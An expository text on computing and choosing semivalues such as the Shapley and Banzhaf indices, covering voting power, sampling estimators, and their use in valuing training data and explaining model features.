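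Even finding out whether a member has any power can be hard. A member with one vote has power only if some of the other members' votes add up to exactly one less than the quota. Luxembourg's lack of power in 1958 was easy to see because the other countries' votes were all even. In general, though, checking for such a sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) cites a related result that, unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to approximate the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor. Such a method would have to distinguish an index of 0 from a tiny positive one.

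Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2018), in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games*, prove that finding votes and a quota that give members chosen amounts of power is intractable for a broad family of semivalues, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, so changing the size weights within that family would not make voting rules easy to design.

These results concern the worst case, and the values are easy to compute for many real voting bodies. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a fast method for games with few distinct voting weights. The Security Council has only two, so we can count coalitions by how many members of each type they contain. An elected member is decisive when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour. This happens in 84 of the 16,384 coalitions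 of the other 14 members, which gives the Banzhaf index of 0.005.

### Counting coalitions by their votes

When the votes are small whole numbers, we can count coalitions by their total votes without listing them. We use dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. In the 1958 Council, for example, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, Luxembourg had 1, and the quota was 12. To count the coalitions France could join, we keep a row with the number of coalitions at each vote total, start with the empty coalition, and add the other countries one at a time. To add a country with w votes, we shift a copy of the row w places to the right and add it to the original, because every coalition counted so far can form with or without the new country.

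| Country added | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
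| Luxembourg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

France is decisive when the others in favour have between 8 and 11 votes. The last row gives 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 such coalitions out of 32, so France's Banzhaf index is 10/32, or 0.313. The table has one row per country and one column per vote total below the quota q, so the work grows with n × q instead of 2^n.

The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on how many countries are in each coalition, so we keep a separate row for each size. France's ten coalitions divide as follows.

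| Other countries in favour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions in which France is decisive | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley weight of each | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/30 |

The index is 1/60 + 5/60 + 8/60 = 14/60, or 0.233. The same three counts give France's value under any other semivalue. For example, if every other country votes yes with probability 0.8, France's binomial value is 0.435.

We do not have to rebuild the table for each member. In the table for all six countries, 6 coalitions have 8 votes. Of these, 3 include France, because the other countries can supply the remaining 4 votes in 3 ways, so 3 leave France out. Repeating this subtraction from left to right removes France from the whole row.

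Kakimura and Terai speed up both steps. They treat the row as the coefficients of a polynomial, the product of one factor (1 + x^w) for each member with w votes. They compute the row for all members with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying polynomials, instead of adding members one by one. To remove a member, they divide by that member's factor, using formal power series, which are polynomials that may have infinitely many terms. They also store running totals, so they can get a sum such as 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 from two entries. A member with w votes then takes about q ÷ w steps, and members with equal votes share the result.

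| Indices of all members | Steps, earlier methods | Steps, Kakimura and Terai |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | n × q | n + q log q |
| Shapley–Shubik | n² × q | n × q log q |

For 1,000 shareholders and a quota of 500,000, this reduces the Banzhaf calculation from about 500 million steps to 10 million, and the Shapley–Shubik calculation from about 500 billion to 10 billion, ignoring constant factors. The method doesn't help when the votes are very large numbers, because the number of columns grows with the quota. For small bodies with such votes, Kakimura and Terai mention a method by Klinz and Woeginger that takes about n² × 2^(n/2) steps whatever the votes are. For 40 members, that is under 2 billion steps, compared with about a trillion coalitions.

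### Estimating by sampling

Counting coalitions by their total votes works because a coalition's worth depends only on that total. When the worth of a set of data is the accuracy of a model trained on it, worth does not depend on any such total, and finding it for each set may take minutes or hours. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

For the Banzhaf index of one player, Bachrach and colleagues toss a fair coin for each of the others and check whether the player is decisive for the resulting coalition. The share of samples in which this happens estimates the index. For a binomial semivalue, we include each other player with probability p instead. For the Shapley value, we draw random orders of arrival and average what the player adds. To be within ε of the true index with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

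k = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

samples. An error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500, and halving the error takes four times as many. The number of players does not appear in the formula, so a game with 1,000 players needs no more samples per player than a game with 20. In games with money, k also grows with the square of the range of possible marginal contributions.

Sampling is a poor method for small games. The 26,500 samples outnumber the coalitions that the other 14 Security Council members can form, and an error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish an elected member, whose index is 0.005, from a null player. Sampling does not contradict the hardness results because it limits the absolute error, while those results concern exact values and errors relative to the size of the index.

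The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any game. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on random voting games with 10 to 13 players and usually reached the target accuracy with about a quarter of the samples it prescribes. Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (*Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, 2018) sampled a game with 18 EU countries in which a motion had to meet quotas for votes, population and number of countries. Averaged over 20 runs, every estimated normalised index was within 0.0004 of the exact value.

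Bachrach and colleagues prove that any deterministic method needs on the order of 2^n ÷ √n worths to guarantee an error below a small multiple of 1/√n. Their proof uses games in which a player is decisive only for coalitions of exactly half the other players, and only for half of those. A method that checks too few of these coalitions may find the player decisive in none, and so cannot tell that player from a null player. Even with random sampling, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than every power of 1/n if the number of samples grows only as a power of n.

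### Making each coalition count for everybody

Checking one player at a time wastes information, because one evaluated coalition can update every player's estimate. This is possible because the Banzhaf value is also the difference between the average worth of coalitions that contain the player and the average worth of those that don't. *Data Banzhaf* calls this method maximum sample reuse and proves that, with it, the number of coalitions needed to bring every player's error below ε grows only logarithmically with n.

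We can see how much this saves by applying the inequality behind the formula for k to all players at once. Suppose there are 100 players, the worths lie between 0 and 1, and adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. We want all the estimates to be within 0.05 of the true values with 95% confidence.

| Method | Worths needed |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf, each player separately | 332,000 |
| Shapley, random orders | 166,000 |
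| Banzhaf, every coalition reused | 27,000 |

Sampling random orders already reuses worths, since each worth is used in the marginal contributions of both the player who has just arrived and the next to arrive. In a voting game, this method needs only about 12,000 worths, because the worth changes once along each order and a binary search can find the pivotal voter.

The difference between two averages works because coin tosses make the other players' presence independent of player i's. The same is true for any binomial semivalue, if every player joins with probability p. It fails for the Shapley value, where coalitions that include i tend to be larger and contain more of everybody else, so the difference would credit i with other players' contributions. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give a version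 that corrects for this and works for all semivalues:

estimate for i = average over the drawn coalitions S of v(S) × c_i(S) ÷ (probability of drawing S)

If i belongs to S, c_i(S) is the weight the rule gives to S without i. Otherwise it is minus the weight the rule gives to S.

Reuse can also make the estimates less accurate, as a very small sample from the project shows. Suppose we draw AB, A, BC and C, with worths 12, 0, 0 and 0. The Banzhaf estimates are 6 for A, 6 for B and −6 for C, while the true values are 9, 3 and 3. C never lowers a coalition's worth, but its estimate is negative because the only productive coalition in the sample happens to leave C out. The error of this method depends on how large the worths are, whereas the error from sampling marginal contributions depends only on how much each player changes them, which is usually much less.

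### Sizes that random coalitions miss

The size weights determine which coalitions a sample has to contain. Choosing a coalition's members by fair coin tosses works well for the Banzhaf value, whose weight lies mostly on mid-sized coalitions, but badly for the Shapley value. With 31 players, the Shapley value gives 1/31 of its weight to what a player adds alone, but tossing a coin for each of the other 30 players produces the empty coalition only about once in a billion draws. Most samples would miss it, and a sample that included it would have to give it a weight of about 35 million.

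The remedy is to draw the size first, with probabilities that suit the rule, and then a random coalition of that size. For the Shapley value we can make all sizes equally likely. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance of the reuse estimate is then at most of the order of log n times the square of the largest worth, divided by the number of coalitions sampled. We can also evaluate every coalition of the extreme sizes, because there are few of them. With 101 players, only 204 coalitions are empty, have one member, lack one member or contain everybody.

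When several rules are compared on one set of evaluated coalitions, a sample designed for one rule may suit another poorly. In a large group, a sample drawn for the Banzhaf value consists almost entirely of mid-sized coalitions, which carry only a small part of the Shapley value's weight. Coalitions drawn from all sizes can be used to estimate either value, though less precisely than a sample designed for that value.

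### Estimators for all semivalues

Reuse still produces large errors when the worths are large. Witter and colleagues reduce these errors with regression adjustment. They fit a simple model f to the sampled worths, compute the values of f exactly, and use sampling only to estimate the values of the remainder, v(S) − f(S). Semivalues are linear, so a player's value in v is its value in f plus its value in the remainder.

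In the project, a rough model might assign 8 to A and 2 to each helper. For the sample AB, A, BC and C, the leftovers are 2, −8, −4 and −2. Applying the difference of averages to these and adding the model's 8, 2 and 2 gives estimates of 8, 6 and 2, much closer to 9, 3 and 3 than the earlier 6, 6 and −6. The model can be wrong, because the leftovers correct its mistakes as the sample grows. But a model is more accurate on the coalitions used to fit it, so leftovers from those coalitions understate its errors on others. Witter and colleagues therefore fit the model on part of the sample and take the leftovers from the rest, rotating the parts.

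The model can be additive or a collection of decision trees, which capture interactions between players and still allow every semivalue to be computed exactly. Witter and colleagues tested both on eight datasets, with the input features of a predictive model as the players and 40 worths per player. For the Shapley value, the average squared error with trees was 11 times lower than with random orders, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP, a popular method that fits an additive formula, and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. Without squaring, the typical error fell from about 4% of the size of the values with random orders to about 1% with trees. With very few worths per player, there is too little data to fit the trees well, and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

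For twelve Beta Shapley and binomial rules, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the tree version's average squared error was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier method, which makes the error itself about 20 times smaller. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because the models under study were also collections of trees, chosen so that the true values could be computed. But the squared error was still 243 times lower on smaller datasets with neural networks, so the advantage does not depend on the models being trees.

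Regression adjustment is less reliable for interactions, which measure what several players add jointly beyond their separate contributions. Thies and colleagues show that for pairs of players under the Shapley weights, the bound on the variance of the correction grows with n instead of log n. The correction can then make the estimates worse, and they recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

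*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many estimators have the same main source of error, which is the variance of the weighted leftovers divided by the number of coalitions drawn. Each leftover's weight is its factor in the reuse formula. Even methods without an explicit model behave as though they had one. The precision therefore depends on the model and on the probabilities with which we draw coalitions, and the paper's method, EASE, chooses both to minimise this variance. It uses a fifth of the budget for a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes with large weighted leftovers, then draws more coalitions of those sizes and fits a new model.

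The first tests of EASE used artificial games of 40 players, built as sums of unanimity games so that the exact values could be computed from the dividends. EASE had the lowest errors of the methods compared for the Shapley value and for the Beta Shapley values with parameters (4, 1) and (1, 4). For binomial values with p equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it was competitive but not always best. Its lead over regression adjustment narrowed as more of the game came from single players and pairs, because an additive model then leaves less for better sampling to correct.

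They found the same pattern on six real tasks, all for the Shapley value. In two of them, the players are the 50 US states, and a coalition's worth is how well a model trained on data from its states' residents predicts incomes in Pennsylvania. EASE clearly beat the other methods there, although the comparison used estimates from a very large sample because nobody can compute the exact values for 50 players. EASE also did best on three tasks with tabular data, but only slightly better than regression adjustment.

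Computing the worths takes most of the running time, so the pilot and the refitting add little. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) reports the same for several Banzhaf estimators, which all took about equally long for the same number of coalitions. The number of worths computed is therefore a fair measure of running time for these methods, and a more precise estimator saves time almost in proportion to the number of coalitions it no longer has to evaluate.

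## Evidence on choosing the weights: valuing training data and explaining models

Machine learning researchers designed most of the estimators in the last section, and their field is also where size weights have been tested most. They study two kinds of game. In data valuation, the setting of Beta Shapley, the players are training examples. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs to a single prediction, such as a patient's symptoms, and a coalition's worth is the model's output when it receives only the coalition's inputs.

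Experiments can check the values given to training data and input features, which is usually impossible in disputes about credit. An experimenter can deliberately mislabel a tenth of the training examples and count how many of them land at the bottom of the ranking. The experimenter can also compare a model trained on the top-ranked examples with one trained on a random selection, or add input features in ranked order and see how quickly the model's output rises. These tests use only the ranking, so the values need not add up to a particular total, and the experimenter can try any weights on coalition size.

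### Small sets, noise and safety margins

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley in 2019. It scores each training example by its Shapley value, where the worth of a set of examples is usually the held-out accuracy of a model trained on them. The obvious alternative was the leave-one-out value, which is close to zero for an example that has a near-duplicate. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Data Shapley selected better training sets in early experiments than leave-one-out or fast approximations of leave-one-out.

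Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the examples. Once the accuracy had levelled off in an order, they stopped training and gave every later example in that order a contribution of 0. This shortcut works because an example adds far less to a large training set than to a small one. Suppose a model trained on m examples has an average accuracy of 90 − 40/√m percent. The 11th example then adds about 0.59 percentage points, and the 1,001st adds about 0.0006. Accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out examples can change only in steps of 0.1 points, so one comparison gives almost no information about what the 1,001st example is worth.

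This is why Kwon and Zou gave small sets more weight in Beta Shapley. The Shapley value puts half its weight on sets that contain more than half of the other examples, compared with only about 6% for Beta Shapley with parameters (4, 1).

*Data Banzhaf* responded to the same noise by proving that equal weights on all sets give the largest safety margin. A case with twelve examples shows how much the margins differ. Suppose X is better than Y by the same amount g whichever of the other ten are present, so that every semivalue puts X ahead of Y by g. The safety margin is the size of the smallest error in the worths that could wipe out this lead, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. It equals g divided by the square root of twice the sum of the squared weights that the rule gives to the 1,024 possible groups of the other ten.

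| Rule | Smallest error that can erase a lead of g |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | 0.7g |
| Shapley value | 5.2g |
| Banzhaf value | 22.6g |

The Banzhaf value performs best because its weights are all equal, which gives the smallest sum of squares for weights that add up to 1. Leave-one-out performs badly because it compares X and Y using only two worths, and an error in either can reverse the comparison.

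The theorem protects against the most damaging error possible. The randomness of training is unlikely to take that form, so Li and Yu fitted p to a model of the noise. A safety margin is a reason to choose the Banzhaf value, but only when the user has no strong view about which sets matter.

Sampling adds a separate error, unrelated to the weights. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) studied a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the K most similar training examples, with no random training. It gave a fast way to compute the exact Shapley values, then compared the exact ranking of examples with the ranking from the usual random-order sampling, given the same computing time. The comparison used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With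 10 held-out examples, τ fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000, which means that only about two pairs in three were in the right order. Two sampling runs also disagreed about a large share of the top 10% of examples.

Comparisons between rules on large datasets are hard to interpret. If Data Banzhaf finds more mislabelled examples than Data Shapley, the reason may be better weights, or just more precise estimates from the same number of trained models.

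### Why no weights may help with selecting data

Choosing training examples by taking the top of a ranking by these values can work badly. Suppose A and B are nearly identical photos of cats, and C and D are nearly identical photos of dogs. A model trained on at least one cat photo recognises 6 held-out cats, and a model trained on at least one dog photo recognises 5 held-out dogs. If each other photo is present with probability p, A and B are each worth 6(1 − p), and C and D are each worth 5(1 − p). Every semivalue except leave-one-out therefore ranks the two cat photos first, and leave-one-out gives all four photos 0.

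Choosing the two highest-ranked photos gives 6 correct answers. Choosing one photo of each animal gives 11, and a random pair gives 9.2 on average. Changing the size weights cannot help, because the values do not reflect that A and B are redundant with each other.

Earlier work had identified conditions under which the top of the ranking is a good choice. Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is the best choice when a set's worth is an increasing function of the sum of its examples' fixed scores. Data with many wrong labels roughly fit this description, since a wrong label does harm in almost any set. Chi and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for games with diminishing returns. Let c be the largest fraction of its contribution that any example loses when it is added to all the other examples instead of to the empty set. The top-ranked examples then achieve at least (1 − c)²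 of the best possible worth. In the photo example c is 1, so this lower bound is 0.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes NASH, a remedy that keeps the same weights. It computes a separate Shapley value for each pair of a training example and a held-out example, which needs no extra training because overall accuracy is the average of the separate results. For a single held-out example, a training example is usually either consistently helpful or consistently harmful, and the sum of the Shapley values in a set then predicts well whether the model will get that held-out example right. NASH adds training examples one at a time, each time picking the one that most increases a total over all held-out examples. In this total, each further gain on the same held-out example counts for less. Unless this discount is very weak, NASH gains more from C than from B after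 choosing A, so it ends up with one photo of each animal.

The experiments used small statistical models on tabular data and two older language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on tasks such as classifying film reviews. On natural data, Data Shapley was sometimes no better than random selection and sometimes worse. It did better on some language tasks, where data quality was uneven, and it improved as the researchers added more wrong labels. NASH beat both Data Shapley and random selection at every selection size the researchers reported. Ranking by other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf, had the same weakness, and NASH improved those too.

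A further experiment kept NASH fixed and varied only the semivalue, so it is better evidence about the weights. The Shapley and Banzhaf values did better than leave-one-out. The Beta Shapley value with parameters (4, 1), which favours small sets, could have an advantage when very few examples were to be selected. But the value with parameters (1, 4), which favours large sets, did poorly even when the selection was very large. The study attributes this to ignoring small sets, which leads to poor early choices that then stay in the selection. Matching p to the share of the data that the final model will use therefore seems to work for small selections but not for large ones.

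### Ranking features

In feature attribution, researchers can compute many values exactly, so sampling error does not affect the comparison. Li and colleagues trained small tree-based models on 12 datasets and ranked the input features of 100 predictions for each. As in their four-player example, they added the features in ranked order and summed the outputs, so a higher score means the influential features come earlier.

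The comparison set the Banzhaf value's score on each of 12 datasets against the best score among ten Beta Shapley values, one of which is the Shapley value itself. The Banzhaf value scored higher on 8 of them, even though picking the best of ten after the fact favours Beta Shapley. Its lead was 6% or less on all but one of those 8. This is good evidence for the Banzhaf weights over the Shapley weights in this task, but the difference is usually small in practice.

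Changing something other than the weights often made more difference. Li and colleagues fitted the additive formula behind the Banzhaf value by minimising the fifth powers of the errors instead of their squares, which penalises the largest errors much more heavily. The new rule outperformed the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets, by under 2% on seven of them and by between 4% and 34% on the other four. It is not additive, so it is not a semivalue. No rule performed best on every dataset.

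They also tested the egalitarian least core. The least core contains the divisions of v(N) that minimise the largest shortfall of any coalition, where a shortfall is the coalition's worth minus what its members receive. The egalitarian least core is the one of these divisions with the smallest sum of squares. It had the best score on two datasets but scored below the Banzhaf value on seven.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, make a stronger case for the least core. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures. A model trained on these pictures may associate the marker with dogs, so adding it to a complete cat picture lowers the score for "cat". Adding it may still raise that score when most of the picture is hidden, so an average over all coalition sizes can make the marker appear to help the model recognise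 the cat. In their experiments, the Shapley value and other methods often gave such features more importance than the least core did.

They prove that moving weight towards larger sets narrows the gap between a semivalue and the least core, provided the marker's average contribution never rises as more of the picture becomes visible. Suppose the marker's size profile is (3, 2, 1, 0, −1). The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1, since the profile falls in a straight line. The Beta Shapley value with parameters (1, 4) is −0.2, and the leave-one-out value is −1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed a nearly straight decline in real pictures, so choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf would have made little difference there, but choosing a rule that favours large sets would have mattered.

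The least core gets the marker right because it gives each player at most its leave-one-out value plus the largest shortfall of any coalition. This limit holds because all the other players together must receive at least their own worth minus that shortfall. The same limit makes the least core a poor general replacement. In the project with a lead and two helpers, no coalition need fall short, so the least core gives A the whole 12 and the helpers nothing. A feature that duplicates another would lose its credit in the same way. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that a heavy emphasis on large sets can hide features that support a prediction when less of the picture is visible.

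The least core also depends on the worths of a few critical coalitions. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes using it to pay creators whose work an AI system draws on. The paper describes a game in which one particular half of the creators is enough to produce the whole value, and an estimate of that game in which either half is enough. The paper's formula for the estimate has "and" in place of "or", but only "or" gives its result. With 20 creators, the estimate is wrong for only about 0.1% of coalitions, yet the largest shortfall rises from 0 to 1/2 because each half can now claim the whole value.

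This example is weaker evidence against the least core than it seems, because the two halves play identical roles in the estimated game and every symmetric rule must therefore treat them alike. The Shapley value gives each creator in the useful half 1/10 in the true game, but it gives every creator 1/20 in the estimated one. A few wrong worths can mislead any of these rules if they concern the coalitions that matter.

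### Explanations that credit nobody

For users who want to explain a model's output, Naudot and colleagues compare the rules by the principles they satisfy, including the familiar axioms and two others that matter for explanations. "Success" requires that at least one player gets a nonzero value unless every coalition is worth 0. "Counterfactuality" requires each player's value to have the same sign as the player's leave-one-out value, or to be 0 when the leave-one-out value is 0. Some rules satisfy these principles only in monotone games, where adding a player never lowers the worth, or in strictly monotone games, where adding one always raises it.

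| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Success | Counterfactuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | No | Yes | Yes | If strictly monotone | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | If monotone | If strictly monotone |
| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Yes | If monotone | If strictly monotone |
| Owen value | Yes | No | Yes | If monotone | If strictly monotone |

The project is monotone but not strictly monotone, and the Shapley value violates counterfactuality in it because each helper gets 2 but has a leave-one-out value of 0. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user plans to remove a single feature. Naudot and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out value for decisions about individual features, and the Shapley or Banzhaf value for a broader picture.

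They use a game with three features to show that success fails for the Banzhaf value. Any one or two of the features have a worth of 1, while all three together have a worth of 0. Each feature adds 1 to the empty set, nothing to a single feature and −1 to a pair, so its Banzhaf value is 0. They show the same failure for the Shapley value with another game, in which only {x1} and {x2, x3} have a worth of 1.

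Both rules give every feature 0 in both games, so the examples do not favour either rule, but they do show what the size weights control. In the game where any one or two features suffice, a feature's value for a given p is 1 − 2p, so its Beta Shapley value is 0.6 with parameters (4, 1) and −0.6 with (1, 4). Depending on the weights, a user could report that all the features helped or that all of them hurt. In the other game, x2 and x3 get 0 under any weights, because their average contribution is 0 at every size.

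Exact cancellation is probably rare in real models, but partial cancellation is likely more common because adding inputs can easily lower a model's output. Partial cancellation would give low scores to features that matter a great deal in particular combinations.

### Changing the worth function

The comparisons so far do not vary the worth function, which often matters more than the weights. Naudot and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when feature x1 is 0 and feature x2 is 1, so a third feature, x3, never affects the output. They pair it with a game in which x1 alone and x2 alone are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. A more direct choice would be to set the features in a coalition to 1 and the others to 0, and to use the classifier's output as the worth.

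| Worth function | Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone or x2 alone is worth 1 | Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| | Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| The classifier's output | Shapley | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | Banzhaf | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the first game, both rules give the largest absolute score to the one feature that the classifier ignores. In the second, both give it 0. Changing the worth function corrects the mistake, but changing the rule does not. Naudot and colleagues report a similar outcome in a published dispute. Critics had shown that Shapley values can conflict with formal definitions of a feature's relevance, and follow-up work traced the failures to the worth function.

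In data valuation, the choice is less visible because training and scoring a model seems to fully specify what a set of data is worth. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that it leaves several things open, including how to handle tiny training sets. A standard regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so the analyst must either change the method for small sets or treat them as worthless. OpenDataVal, a popular software package, ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the problem.

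Another open choice is the scale of the score. Mean squared error and its square root always agree about which of two models is better, yet they can rank training examples differently. Suppose three examples X, Y and Z produce models with these errors:

| Training set | X | Y | X, Z | Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 81 | 100 | 25 | 9 |
| Square root | 9 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The worth of a set here is minus its error. On the squared scale, X is better than Y by 19 without Z and worse by 16 with Z, so X leads by 1.5 under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. On the square-root scale, X is better by 1 without Z and worse by 2 with Z, so Y leads by 0.5 under both values. With other binomial weights, X leads when p is below 0.54 on the squared scale, but only when p is below 0.33 on the square-root scale. Leave-one-out ranks Y first on both scales, because its ranking depends only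 on which removal leaves the worse model.

Diehl and Wilson measured how much such choices matter on three classification and two regression datasets. They varied one choice at a time: the size below which a training set counts as untrained (up to 10% of the data), the error scale for regression, and the penalty for a false alarm in classification. They scaled the payouts to average 1 per example. On a credit dataset, changing the rule for small sets could move the median example's Shapley payout by about 5, and some payouts by up to 15. Between 2% and 5% of all examples moved in or out of the bottom 10% depending on the choice, so if an analyst deleted the bottom 10% as bad data, a large share of the deletions would depend on a choice that nobody had examined.

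These figures compare the most and least favourable settings for each example, so a typical change would matter less. But in practice an analyst makes several of these choices at once.

The weights matter for only one of the three choices, the rule for small sets. When Diehl and Wilson changed that rule, Banzhaf rankings barely moved, because the Banzhaf index gives small sets almost no weight. Under the other two changes, they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings. With 1,000 examples, contributions to sets of fewer than 100 carry practically none of the Banzhaf weight, 10% of the Shapley weight, and about 34% of the Beta Shapley weight with parameters (4, 1) or 81% with (16, 1). Kwon and Zou favoured small sets, but the worth of these sets depends most on arbitrary decisions. Diehl and Wilson did not test Beta Shapley, but these shares suggest that it would be the most sensitive to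 the rule for small sets.

A dishonest analyst could exploit this freedom with little extra computation. Most of the computation goes into training the models, and the analyst can train each one once, score it in many ways and keep the version that gives a favoured group the most value. If the open choice is the penalty for a false alarm, the search is even easier. A group's total value is linear in that penalty, so the best setting for the group is always at one end of the plausible range. If the choice is how to treat small sets, the analyst can adjust each size separately, because a semivalue is a sum over sizes.

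Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, report steadier values. The players are nine sources of preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better, used to adjust a language model's behaviour. Valuing the sources directly would take 511 training runs, one for each non-empty coalition. The researchers trained only nine models, one per source, and combined these models' outputs to approximate the rest. The approximation errors were at most twice the differences between training runs repeated with another random seed.

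Tamine and colleagues then scored the results with three reward models, which rate answers, and found broadly similar Shapley values under all three. Two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart on the scale of one reward model, UltraRM, which comes from the same paper as the preference data. This agreement does not contradict Diehl and Wilson, because Tamine and colleagues changed only the reward model and kept the training procedure fixed, and with nine large sources no coalition is too small to train on.

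Diehl and Wilson suggest that honest analysts could use the same search to test their own results. An analyst who wants to pay data suppliers could list the defensible worth functions in advance, compute each supplier's value under every one, and publish the range. If a supplier's payment varies between half and twice the average, choosing more carefully between Shapley and Banzhaf weights will not settle what that supplier deserves.
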